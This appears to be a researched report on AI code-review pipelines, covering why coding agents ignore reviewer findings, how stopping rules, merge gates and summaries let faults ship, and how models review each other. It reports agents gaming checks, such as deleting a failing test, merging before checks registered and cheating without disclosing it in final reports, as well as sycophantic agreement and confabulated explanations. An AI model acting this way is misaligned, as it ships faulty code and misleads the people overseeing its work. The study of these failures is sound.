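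The models improved but levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback. On multiple-choice questions, they often returned to the same one or two options even after being told these were wrong. The researchers classified the remaining errors for two versions of Claude 3.7 and attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the task, to failure to use clear and accurate feedback.

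The researchers don't know what causes the resistance. They found no significant link between a model's initial confidence and its later improvement, so overconfidence doesn't seem to explain it. Familiarity with the subject and the complexity of the reasoning didn't explain it either.

Those models are now old, and a newer result is more encouraging. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model incorporated feedback in 95.6% of artificial test cases. But researchers had planted the faults in those cases, so the model didn't have to abandon an answer it had reasoned its way to.

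A third explanation is that the agent favours finishing over checking. The Superpowers report and Meiklejohn's account both fit this, as does Anthropic's finding that some models began wrapping up work early as they approached what they believed was their context limit. This behaviour was strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and largely absent in the later Opus 4.5. Those agents had no deadline, so an agent may hurry even when its user hasn't asked it to.

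Finally, the agent may have judged the finding to be wrong, for example by dismissing a failing test as unrelated to its change. Sometimes this judgement is correct. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* reports a study of olympiad problems in which a model reviewed its own answers and wrongly rejected 18 correct ones. When revising, it kept 15 of those 18 and changed the other three to wrong answers. It kept only 9 of the 41 wrong answers that it had rightly rejected.

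The model resisted bad criticism far more often than good criticism. It may have assessed each critique, or it may have solved the problem again and reached the same correct answer without considering the critique. The study was a small pilot, and the paper describes the behaviour as inertia.

### How to tell the explanations apart

An investigator should first exclude cases in which the agent tried to use the finding and failed. In one example from *Seq@K* (2026), a rubric required GPT-5.2 to base a refusal on the user's gender. The model reworded its refusal on each attempt but kept basing it on the user's netball team. It responded to the feedback without making the required change, so this is a failure of repair.

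For the remaining cases, the four explanations predict different records and different responses to a change in the pipeline:

| Explanation | What the records should show | What should increase uptake |
|---|---|---|
| The finding was missing from the working context | The model's input at the time of the decision lacks the finding or contains a weakened version | Putting the reviewer's exact words in that input |
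| The agent gave more weight to its own reasoning | The finding is present, but the agent repeats its earlier argument | Giving the code and finding to a new agent without that argument |
| The agent favoured finishing | The agent accepts the finding or leaves it undisputed, then moves on | Removing the deadline or making the check quicker |
| The agent judged the finding wrong | The agent disputes a specific claim, perhaps after opening the file or running a test | Attaching a test that demonstrates the fault |

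A team could try this with the invoice endpoint by saving the session just before the coding agent responds to the finding, then replaying it many times with one change at a time. Suppose the agent usually leaves the code alone but fixes it when the team attaches a test in which one customer downloads another's invoice. That would suggest the agent had doubted the finding. If the test made no difference but removing a deadline did, the preference for finishing would be the more likely explanation.

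The team should also include some false findings. If every finding were correct, a change that made the agent accept all of them would look like a success, even though the agent might only have become more obedient. More than one explanation can apply at once, since an agent in a hurry may be more likely to decide that a finding is wrong.

### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

Asking the agent seems like an easier way to find out. Both moskhome5 and Meiklejohn did so, and each received a clear admission that matched the user's view of what had gone wrong.

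A model explains a decision in a separate computation, after making it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that nothing guarantees that this later computation draws on whatever caused the original choice. The model may construct a plausible reason from the conversation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, calls this confabulation and notes that training rewards fluent, knowledgeable text rather than faithful accounts of a model's own processing.

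Meiklejohn had told the agent during the session that the show was happening right then, so anyone who read the transcript could have suggested urgency as the motive. The agent's answer therefore doesn't show that it had any special knowledge of the cause.

A contrite tone isn't evidence that an agent's explanation of its mistake is accurate. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models explained themselves after learning that they had misjudged an author's age. They blamed the text or the setup in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 opened its explanation by thanking the user in 108 of 114 sessions. The paper concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its judgement.

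Some agents also agree too readily when a user challenges them. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* reports that Codex went along with a user's false claim in all six replies to pushback, without mentioning that the project's files contradicted it. Claude Code, the product in both the Superpowers and Meiklejohn cases, never went along with the false claim in these tests. That makes it less likely that Claude was simply agreeing with its users in those cases, but it doesn't show that Claude knew why it had acted as it did.

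An agent's explanation can still be useful as a hypothesis. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that when another model read the best models' explanations, it corrected about a third of its wrong predictions about their behaviour. Some explanations were still badly misleading. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 explained a choice between pedestrians, then contradicted that explanation in its answer when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

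Reasoning recorded before the decision is usually better evidence than an explanation requested afterwards. The three models that cheated in Ozer and Nti's main experiment recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of runs, but clearly disclosed it in their final reports in only 27%. Even the earlier reasoning may omit the real cause, so replaying the same request with no concert in progress is an easier way to test the agent's claim about urgency. If the agent still edits the database directly, urgency was probably not the main reason.

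## How does code ship with open findings when no agent decided to overrule them?

Even if no agent rejects a finding, the pipeline's own rules can let code ship with it still open. A review loop may stop after a fixed number of rounds, a merge gate may allow the merge because no check has failed even though none has started, or a summary may list a blocking finding as a suggestion.

The evidence on stopping rules and merge gates comes mostly from single runs and practitioners' reports. Controlled studies cover some of the ways findings get lost between agents, but mostly in tasks other than code review.

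### A bypass that survived three rounds of review

The clearest example comes from *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree*, which the security vendor Contrast Security published in July 2026. The company asked a coding agent to build a safer way for users to change their email address. The user would confirm their password, the application would send a token to the existing address, and the change would take effect only if the user presented the token within 24 hours.

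The coding agent built this as specified but left an older endpoint in place. That endpoint could change anything in a user's record, including the email address, without a token, so anyone who used it could skip the new check.

In the first round, the security reviewer reported the bypass as the only blocking finding. The coding agent then made the old endpoint return an error for any request that contained an email address. This broke other software that sent back the whole user record, email included, as part of ordinary updates. The coding agent repaired those updates in the second round, but four reviewers then reported the bypass again, and the number of blocking findings rose to seven. The third round didn't fix the bypass either. The loop ended because it had reached its limit, with 37 findings open, 7 of them blocking.

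Contrast attributes the failure partly to the reviewers' wording. They agreed about the fault but asked for three different repairs:

| Requested repair | Effect on a request that contains an email address |
|---|---|
| Reject it | The endpoint returns an error and changes nothing |
| Strip the email | The endpoint removes the email address, then processes the rest |
| Ignore the email | The endpoint processes the request but leaves the email address unchanged |

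The coding agent received these as separate items in one list, and Contrast argues that it couldn't satisfy all three in a single revision. That can't be the whole explanation, because any of the three would have closed the bypass, and the last two have the same effect for the person sending the request. The second-round repair presumably reopened the bypass by removing the error, though Contrast doesn't publish the code.

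Contrast's other explanation is that the old endpoint had to behave consistently with the new confirmation process, but the agent revised one file at a time. The company didn't repeat the run with identical wording from every reviewer, so it can't separate the two causes. An orchestrator could still have removed the contradiction by replacing the three requests with one testable requirement that the old endpoint never change an email address and that other updates keep working.

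This was an experiment, and Contrast doesn't report that the code reached users. A pipeline that merges whatever the loop produces would have shipped it.

### Why running out of rounds looks like success

A simple review loop might follow these instructions:

```
repeat up to 3 times:
    review the code
    if there are no blocking findings, leave the loop
    revise the code
open the pull request
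```

The last line runs whether the reviewer is satisfied or the loop has used up its three rounds. Unless the loop also passes on its reason for stopping, the next step receives the code with no record of which happened. Contrast describes the problem as a failure to distinguish "done" from "done trying". This version also doesn't review the third revision.

Published systems have similar rules. *AstroReview* (2025) describes a loop that reviews and refines telescope proposals. The loop sets the same stop flag whether the proposal's text and score have settled or the limit of three rounds has been reached. The text and score could also settle because the agents are deadlocked. The system's builders saw authors' agents make superficial edits and reviewers repeat essentially the same comments.

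Earlier coding systems also stopped for reasons unrelated to quality. According to *Code as Agent Harness*, ChatDev stops after a fixed number of phases, after ten rounds, or when two consecutive rounds produce identical code. Identical code might mean that the work is finished or that the coding agent ignored a finding.

A higher round limit helps only if the agents are making progress. In the case study *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a loop audited eight files until a full audit returned no findings, in round nine. A three-round limit would have stopped it before any full audit came back clean. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), by contrast, agents trying to repair automated tests never succeeded in three of ten groups of scenarios. One sequence produced 113 consecutive reports without a runnable test. In another case, a scenario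 kept failing until its seventh retry, when deleting the test case made the problem appear solved. A loop that stops only at zero findings can therefore end without fixing the problem if an agent can remove the check that produces the findings.

Watching for errors doesn't reliably detect a stuck loop. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) studied 147 incidents on a platform where agents write, test and repair software. In one, an agent made the same tool call 54 times in eleven minutes, and every call succeeded. It stopped only when a person ended the run.

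The same platform treated a stalled repair, an exhausted budget, and a correctly suppressed duplicate request as the same fatal outcome. Because that outcome was a failure, it didn't let unfinished work pass as complete, but it hid what had gone wrong, or whether anything had. Shaikh and colleagues recommend reporting each situation separately, although they hadn't yet built this. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) also argues for named end states and for never counting an error as success. It offers no data, but the change takes little work because the program running the loop already has the reason it stopped.

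It is unknown how often loops run out of rounds with serious findings still open. Contrast Security reports that most runs in its wider tests converged cleanly, but it gives no figures. In another post, the company claims that when the agent knows how to fix a fault once prompted, one round of review is enough in the vast majority of cases and two rounds handle the rest. The email case may therefore be unusual. Contrast proposes sending a run to a person when the number of blocking findings stops falling.

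### Correct authentication removed in the last round

Conflicting reviews can also undo a working fix. In *Too Many Cooks*, Contrast Security asked a coding agent for an administrative endpoint that deleted database records. The first draft didn't check who was making the request. The reviewers caught this, and the coding agent added checks that the user was logged in and was an administrator.

Five of the six reviewers were then satisfied. The sixth, which compared the code with the specification, reported the new authentication as a high-severity finding. The specification didn't require authentication, and the reviewer had instructions to flag any additions to it. The coding agent removed the checks in its final edits, and afterwards anyone on the network could delete records.

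The coding agent changed the code deliberately, but nobody had decided that the product reviewer should prevail over the security reviewer. The pipeline put all high-severity findings in one list with no rule for ranking them, and it did not carry forward a record that the authentication existed because of an earlier finding. The security reviewer had no open finding by then because the coding agent had already fixed the fault.

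Contrast argues that security will tend to lose such conflicts because security findings usually require more code, product findings often require less, and removing the disputed code is the easiest way to satisfy the most complaints. This is plausible but rests on one case. In the email run, the coding agent also faced conflicting requests, but it didn't delete the new security feature to resolve them.

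The original fault was arguably in the specification, since the product reviewer had followed its instructions correctly. In a separate test, Contrast had four reviewers inspect six specifications before any code existed. The reviewers flagged all four that contained deliberate flaws and found a real weakness in at least one of the two that Contrast had considered secure. A similar review might have added an authentication requirement to the deletion endpoint's specification, and the product reviewer would then have had no reason to object.

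Both cases are single runs described by a company that sells security products, and neither post includes the full record. The broader claim that extra rounds can destroy correct work has better evidence. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, revise faulty Python functions three times, even if an earlier revision was already correct. When the model received test results for its current code, 82% of the programs were correct after the first revision, 67% after the second and 69% after the third. In 16% of the runs, the model produced a correct program but ended with an incorrect one.

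Those runs had no competing reviewers, and a stronger model might have left correct code unchanged. But they show that the last version isn't necessarily the best one, which matters for any pipeline that ships the latest version when it reaches its round limit.

### A merge before any check had registered

A merge gate can let code through because it has nothing to block on. Meiklejohn, whose app for following live music featured in the database incident, found this in March 2026. *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) explains that GitHub's merge button was green for a few seconds after a pull request was opened, because the automated checks had not yet registered as required.

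Claude Code pushed its changes, opened a pull request and merged it before any checks appeared. Meiklejohn noticed because merged pull requests showed no checks at all, passed or failed. The checks then ran on code already in the main branch, and sometimes failed. The merges had technically satisfied the project's protection rule, because there were no checks to enforce at the time.

Meiklejohn writes that Claude "learned" to use the gap. The agent may instead have just run the three commands in quick succession, which would have had the same result. Meiklejohn doesn't report how many pull requests merged this way. He also doesn't publish the repository's settings, so it isn't clear whether a different configuration would have closed the gap.

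The same timing could let code merge before an AI reviewer finishes. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare reports a median AI review time of 3 minutes and 39 seconds in *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). If a project's gate opened for even a few seconds before the review registered, a coding agent could merge the invoice endpoint minutes before the reviewer reported that it leaked customers' bills. A gate that fails closed would prevent this because it blocks the merge when a review result is missing.

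### Summaries that weaken a finding

Some findings are weakened before they reach the agent that should act on them. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) documents this in a controlled study of office tasks. A reviewer received requests that another agent must not carry out yet, such as sending a document that still needed security approval. The reviewer correctly identified the obstacle in all 1,296 trials of the main experiment. A model then wrote a handoff, and a separate agent chose an action after reading the handoff but not the full policy.

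The researchers varied how the handoff was written. They then recorded how often it weakened or lost the obstacle, and how often the final agent chose a forbidden action:

| Handoff | Obstacle weakened or lost | Forbidden action |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reviewer's finding passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Summary that kept a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Simulated chain of summaries | 97.2% | 31.9% |
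| Unresolved approval left to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |

Often the handoff still mentioned the problem. One handoff described the missing approval as a formality that shouldn't delay the deadline, and the final agent acknowledged that the approval was missing but asked to send the document anyway.

The damaged handoffs usually lacked the instruction to stop. In a separate comparison, the final agent chose a forbidden action 81.2% of the time after a damaged handoff. Adding a description of the unmet requirement lowered the rate only to 73.4%, but labeling the requirement as a blocker lowered it to zero. The size of the effect is partly explained by Sun and colleagues' instruction to the final agent to stop for explicit blockers but not for caveats. They also designed several of the handoffs to make the finding harder to preserve, so these percentages aren't estimates for ordinary pipelines.

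Long chains of summaries are a particular risk. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested how well six models passed on knowledge they had worked out themselves. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and that loss disappeared when each summary was written from the original record. This suggests that an orchestrator should keep the reviewer's report and summarise from it each time, instead of shortening its own last summary.

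An orchestrator can also fail to pass on a detail it has. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), where an orchestrator delegated coding to subagents, this happened in 29 of 292 builds (9.9%). The count is a lower bound because it excludes details that the orchestrator sent only after the code was written. The omitted details were requirements such as field names, not review findings, but a finding takes the same route from an orchestrator to a fixer.

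### Coordinators that lower a finding's severity

In Cloudflare's system, up to seven specialised reviewers report to a coordinating agent, which can change what their findings lead to. It removes duplicates, judges how serious each problem is and drops findings it considers speculative, trivial or false. If it is unsure, it can read the source code. A critical finding blocks the merge, but an otherwise clean change with a single warning is still approved with comments. Cloudflare says the system is biased towards approval.

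This filtering is useful because developers learn to ignore reviewers that raise too many doubtful problems. The risk is that the coordinator could wrongly downgrade a critical finding to a warning. Because the coordinator writes the verdict, it wouldn't be overriding one, and the approval would look like any other. Cloudflare reports 159,103 findings from 131,246 reviews in a month, but not how many correct findings the coordinator dropped or downgraded. The coordinator's power to lower a finding's severity is documented, but the resulting loss of correct findings is an inference.

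Two of Cloudflare's rules for repeat reviews could also close a finding without any agent deciding to overrule it. The coordinator must repeat every unfixed finding in its new report, because the system treats any finding it leaves out, even by mistake, as fixed and closes the comment thread. The system also treats a finding as resolved if the developer replies "acknowledged". That is a reasonable way to respect a human engineer's decision, but if a coding agent writes the replies, the rule would let it close a finding without changing any code.

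### References to code that has since changed

Suppose the reviewer reports the missing permission check at line 40 of a file. Before the fixer reaches that finding, another fix adds 15 lines near the top. The fault is now at line 55, but the fixer may look at line 40, see nothing wrong and mark the finding as invalid. This example is hypothetical, based on how line numbers work.

The nearest measurement concerns test reports instead of line numbers. Gao and colleagues gave two models correct programs, each with a failure report from an earlier, faulty version presented as current. The larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, broke 34 of 135 correct programs, compared with 4 when the report was up to date. In one case, the old report led the smaller model to restore an already corrected error in a cipher in all five attempts.

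Not all of this damage came from the outdated information. Irrelevant text of the same length led the larger model to break 17 programs, and the difference from the 34 wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Both models are also small and old by current standards. The researchers propose recording the exact version of the code that each report describes and rerunning the check if the code has changed.

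### A reviewer that couldn't run the code

A reviewer may approve a change it failed to run, perhaps because a package wouldn't install or a command timed out. If it reports only that it found no problems, the orchestrator can't distinguish this from a successful check. This failure is also inferred for code review, although related work documents its parts.

In one case from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of web search, a subagent couldn't open a page because the site blocked automated visitors. It didn't tell the orchestrator, which kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Instructing subagents to report such failures was among the remedies that brought only limited gains. *VerifierBench* (2026), by contrast, describes eight cases in which agents built automated checkers but never got them to accept a correct example in full, and every agent admitted this in its final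 response. Such an admission helps only if the orchestrator reads it and treats the check as incomplete.

Timeouts create a similar gap. Cloudflare's system stops most reviewers after five minutes and marks a reviewer as failed if it produces no output for 60 seconds. It retries some failures, but if a coordinator judged a change using only the reports it received, a missing security review would look the same as one with no findings.

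The coding agent's own checks may not make up for gaps in the review. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents ran a recognised check after only 6% to 14% of their editing steps before editing again or finishing. The researchers gave their reviewer access to the coding agent's working environment so that it could run checks itself.

The software that runs the checks can lose their results. In the experiments behind *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a defect in the test software made 282 of the verifiers' tests fail on every program, including one known to be correct. The researchers discarded these tests as invalid, so their analysis did not count any real faults the tests might have found. An unadjusted release gate counted the same tests as failures. The researchers discovered the defect only after the runs had finished.

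## How well do models check each other's work?

A second model often catches faults that the first one missed, but it can also break working code. In the most direct test, review by one leading model raised another's pass rate by 18 percentage points, but when the two models swapped roles, review lowered the pass rate by nearly 9 points. The reviewer's ability seems to matter at least as much as whether it is a different model from the coding agent.

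Most of this evidence comes from controlled studies of small tasks. A practitioner's experiment covers faults that appear only once code is in use, and two observational studies record how developers reacted to AI review comments on public projects.

### Four kinds of independence

A reviewer is independent to the extent that whatever led the coding agent into an error doesn't mislead the reviewer too.

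The easiest way to make a reviewer somewhat independent is to start it in a new session, where it sees the code but not the conversation in which the coding agent wrote it. In the invoice example, the reviewer wouldn't read the coding agent's reasoning that a login check was enough. But if the reviewer and the coding agent are the same model, the reviewer could still make the same assumption.

A reviewer with a different prompt from the coding agent's will focus on different things. For example, the coding agent might be told to write an endpoint that returns an invoice, while the reviewer is told to check which users can access each customer's data. A different model has had different training and may have different gaps in its knowledge, although models from competing companies may have learned from much of the same text.

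Running the code also makes the review more independent, because a program's output doesn't depend on what either model believes. If the reviewer logs in as one customer and downloads another's invoice, it has clearly found a fault. But the reviewer has to think of that test. If it logged in only as the invoice's owner, as the original tests did, it would miss the fault too.

Experiments often change several things about the reviewer at once. When a review goes to another company's model, the reviewer usually also gets a fresh context and new system instructions, so it is hard to tell which change helped.

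### Why a second reviewer may add little

Suppose reviewers A and B each find 60% of the faults. How many they find together depends on how often B misses a fault that A has missed:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A misses)

Suppose models A and B each miss 40% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, B misses 40% of the faults that A missed, so 16% of all faults escape both and the pair finds 84%. If they miss exactly the same faults, 40% escape and B adds nothing. If B misses 70% of what A missed, 28% escape and the pair finds 72%.

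*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured this overlap with planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each item contained five planted errors. Ten review setups each reviewed every item three times, for a total of 900 reviews.

In one comparison, Claude in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 errors and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, or 57%, whereas they would have found about 64% if their misses had been unrelated. GPT-5.4 missed 69% of the errors that Claude had missed, compared with 57% of all the errors.

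Two fresh Claude reviews together found 43% of the errors, and replacing one of them with a GPT-5.4 review raised coverage by 14 points. The difference was statistically significant, but it doesn't show that mixing models caused the improvement, because GPT-5.4 was also the better reviewer. Neither of Claude's other two runs found more than 37 errors. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors in the 29 items where Song could make the comparison, against 57% for the mixed pair, and that gap may be due to chance.

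Song also compared pairs of reviews to see what share of the errors found by either review were found by both. The average was 52% when both reviewers were fresh Claude sessions, 46% for Claude paired with GPT-5.4, and 37% for Claude paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from Google. This fits the idea that different models miss partly different errors. However, a weak reviewer also lowers the overlap because it finds fewer errors overall.

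The case for using a different model was weaker for code alone. Song scored reviews with F1, which rewards finding more of the errors and raising fewer false alarms. Claude in a fresh session scored 40.7% on the code items, higher than every setup that used another company's model. Those setups did better on the tutorials. There were only ten items of each type, so this pattern needs to be tested again before it is treated as general.

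Asking the same model to look again in the same session did not help. Claude's second pass over its own work scored 21.7% across all items, compared with 28.6% for one review in a fresh session. This was the only setup that differed significantly from the fresh session.

The percentages are rough. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors, and it gave credit for naming the right line even if the reviewer had described a different problem. It also checked the findings for Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found. Song couldn't check the records of the Claude reviews against raw model output, and excluded one run because its origin was uncertain.

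### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Other researchers have found overlapping errors across many more models, mostly outside code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, according to Song's summary, the two models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some agreement is inevitable because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers. More worryingly, accurate models agreed in their errors more often than weak ones did, so a team that pairs the two best models it can buy may get less independence than it expects.

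In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In a pipeline that decides by majority vote, reviewers could likewise outvote the only one that found a fault.

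Models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

The closest evidence from programming is about writing code rather than reviewing it. In a well-known 1986 experiment, 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program, and their versions often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 23 models, five coding products and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an initial screening and were then tested on a million random inputs.

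Two or more programs failed together on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been unrelated. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points, when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them, which isn't always the same one. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by several companies' agents. Among pairs of programs that came from different products and had both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

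A reviewer that shared this misconception would probably approve the faulty formula. That is an inference, because Ron and colleagues didn't ask any agent to review the programs.

Their results also show that partial independence still helps. When the researchers grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per trio. One very bad program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and two correct programs could outvote it. Voting couldn't remove mistakes shared by at least two programs in a trio, and the worst trio still failed on 419 inputs.

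### Do models go easy on their own code?

A model that reviews its own work might fail to detect faults, or it might detect them but judge them too leniently. Researchers have tested for the second problem by asking models to grade their own answers and those of other models.

Models differ in how they score their own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too generously, and that GPT and Claude judges also tended to favour other models from their own family. Two weaker Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, was harder on its own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) cautions that many earlier experiments failed to separate favouritism from answer quality. A model that writes better answers than its rivals will correctly prefer its own most of the time.

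*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten models on a task closer to code review: judging patches, which are small changes to existing code. The models rated a patch as more correct and less risky when the prompt presented it as their own work. They also approved insecure patches more often, especially when the patch appeared in the model's own previous turn.

This is a good reason to start the reviewer in a fresh session, which is easy to do, but Song found only a small benefit. Claude's F1 was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the conversation where it had written the work. The difference wasn't significant, and Claude found mostly the same errors in both. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Song counted the errors the reviewer reported, whereas *Self-Attribution Bias* measured how the reviewer judged the work and whether it approved it. A fresh session may make a model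 judge the faults it finds more strictly without helping it find more.

### Claude and Codex review each other's programs

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested an arrangement many developers use, where one company's agent writes the code and another's reviews it. They used Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. The tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems with hidden tests. They chose problems rated medium or hard that appeared after the models' training data ended, and kept the 116 for which every setup produced a usable program.

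In the six setups, each of the two models worked alone, reviewed its own drafts, and reviewed the other's drafts. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run any code. It had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version, which was then judged by hidden tests. The reviewer therefore had the authority to rewrite the draft, and the writer could not reject its findings, whether they were right or wrong.

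| Writer | Reviewer | Tasks passed | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Cost per task |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude | Codex | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |
| Codex | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 |
| Codex | Codex | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| Codex | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |

Both reviewers improved Codex's drafts, but Codex's reviews made Claude's drafts worse. All three effects were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though the harm to Claude's drafts was only narrowly significant (p = 0.046).

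Programs drafted by Codex and reviewed by Claude passed 89.7% of the tasks, compared with 82.8% when the roles were reversed, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.144). The study supports adding Claude's review to a Codex draft and leaving Codex's review off a Claude draft, but it doesn't establish that one order produces better final programs than the other.

The counts help to explain the asymmetry. Codex wrote 33 failing drafts, and Claude repaired 26 of them while breaking 5 of the 83 that worked. Claude wrote only 10 failing drafts, so even a perfect reviewer could have raised its score by less than nine points. Codex repaired 3 of them and broke 13 of Claude's 106 working drafts.

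Codex also broke 12% of the working programs Claude had written, compared with 7% of its own. In one case, it replaced a working method for finding a median with a new one that failed the tests. From the examples they read, Xiang and colleagues got the impression that Codex tended to start over when uncertain, while Claude kept the writer's structure and changed one detail. They didn't measure how often either model did this.

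In one of the fixes, Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test software from reading the draft program. The researchers inspected only selected cases, so it's unclear how many of the 26 fixes involved no programming error.

Codex gained 12.9 points from reviewing its own drafts and 18.1 points from Claude's review, but self-review was cheaper and faster. Claude was the stronger programmer, so its advantage as a reviewer may come from greater ability and not from noticing different errors. These results therefore don't show that a reviewer has to be a different model. Claude alone passed two more tasks than Codex with Claude's review, at about half the cost, which matters to a team that can choose either model to write the code.

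Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude's self-review changed so little because Claude had already checked its work while writing. Claude took 86 seconds per task on its own, compared with 39 for Codex. Their explanation is plausible, but the extra time isn't direct evidence of extra checking.

The experiment covers one pair of models and short, self-contained programs. A reviewer in a real project may have to follow a change through many files, but it can often run the tests, which could prevent some of the harmful rewrites. The prompt may have encouraged needless changes because it asked for a final program every time. The researchers propose asking the reviewer to decide whether a change is necessary before it writes any code.

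### Faults that models explain only when asked

Contest problems have hidden tests for wrong answers, but some faults appear only when many people use a program or several copies of it run at once. *The Bug That Shipped*, a newsletter post from Vagabond Research, reports an experiment on such faults. Five leading models wrote code for ten common situations that can cause problems in production, then reviewed their own work in the same session. Over 3,000 trials, they caught the critical fault 13% of the time in an open-ended review. When the prompt asked directly about the situation, they explained it every time.

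One task was to write a function that retries a request when another company's server is down. The models' code made each client wait one second before retrying, then two, then four. If 1,000 clients follow the same schedule, they can all retry at once and overload the server again. Adding a random delay prevents this. Between 4% and 63% of the open-ended reviews mentioned the problem, depending on the model. When asked what would happen if 1,000 clients used the function at once, every model described the failure and recommended the fix.

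In another task, the models wrote a scheduler for jobs such as processing payments. If a company runs two copies of the service, both copies process every payment. The models had added a lock, but it only stops two parts of the same copy from interfering with each other and has no effect on the other copy. Four of the five models never reported the duplicate processing in their own reviews, and the fifth reported it 8% of the time.

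In a third case, the reviewing model praised the code for handling one row at a time, when it actually exported a database table by loading the whole table into memory. When asked about a table of 500 million rows, the same model calculated that the server would run out of memory.

The experiment isn't peer-reviewed, and its two main figures measure different abilities. A question about 1,000 simultaneous clients gives away part of the answer, so the perfect score shows that the models could recognize these failures when prompted, not that they would find them in unfamiliar code. A fair test of direct questions would also include code that handles the situation correctly, to see whether the models report a nonexistent fault because the question implies one.

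The 13% covers only ten situations involving subtle problems that matter mainly at scale, so it isn't a general detection rate either. Vagabond Research acknowledges that a side project with ten users won't run into these problems. A reviewer that doesn't know how a company will run the code might reasonably leave them out of its review.

The results suggest when each kind of independence helps. A different model would have helped with some faults. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 99% of one type of fault, involving parts of a program that run at the same time, but only 4% of the retry problems, on which Codex 5.3 did best. Almost every review missed the duplicate payments, so changing the model would hardly have helped there, but changing the question did help.

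A team could therefore give its reviewer a list of specific questions along with the general request to find problems. For the invoice endpoint, one question might be "What happens if a logged-in customer asks for someone else's invoice?" Such a list only covers failures that somebody has already thought of.

### What developers do with AI review comments

In a controlled study such as Yang and colleagues' mathematics experiment, researchers can calculate how often the reviewer is right. Real pull requests have no answer key, so researchers often use developers' reactions instead.

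*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, the study in which developers rejected 56.3% of the comments they answered, covers 31,073 comments from CodeRabbit's AI reviewer. Developers accepted 36.4% of them, and the remaining 7.3% led to a discussion. The rejections had these reasons:

| Reason for rejection | Share of rejections |
|---|---:|
| The reported fault wasn't real | 43.3% |
| The developer had deliberately chosen a simpler or weaker solution | 23.7% |
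| The developer preferred to write the code another way | 18.3% |
| The suggestion went beyond the purpose of the pull request | 10.0% |
| Someone had already made the change or was dealing with the issue | 4.7% |

The study counts a comment as valid if the developer rejected it because of a deliberate choice or personal preference, which was the case for 42% of the rejections. In one example, CodeRabbit correctly pointed out that a function didn't handle errors, and the developer replied that the team didn't intend to handle them while the product was a prototype. Counting these rejected comments and the accepted ones, about 60% of the answered comments were valid by the study's definitions.

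A developer who calls a finding false may be mistaken. In one case, CodeRabbit warned that a page might keep requesting data forever. The developer replied that the server decides when to stop, but that resolves the concern only if the server does so correctly. In the invoice example, a developer who believed the login check was enough could reject the reviewer's finding as a false alarm, and the study would then count a serious, correct finding against the reviewer.

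The labels add some uncertainty. GPT-5.1 classified nearly all the replies and was instructed to record a rejection unless the developer clearly accepted the suggestion or brought in a colleague, so a vague reply would count as a rejection. Its labels agreed substantially but not perfectly with human labels on a sample of 297 comments.

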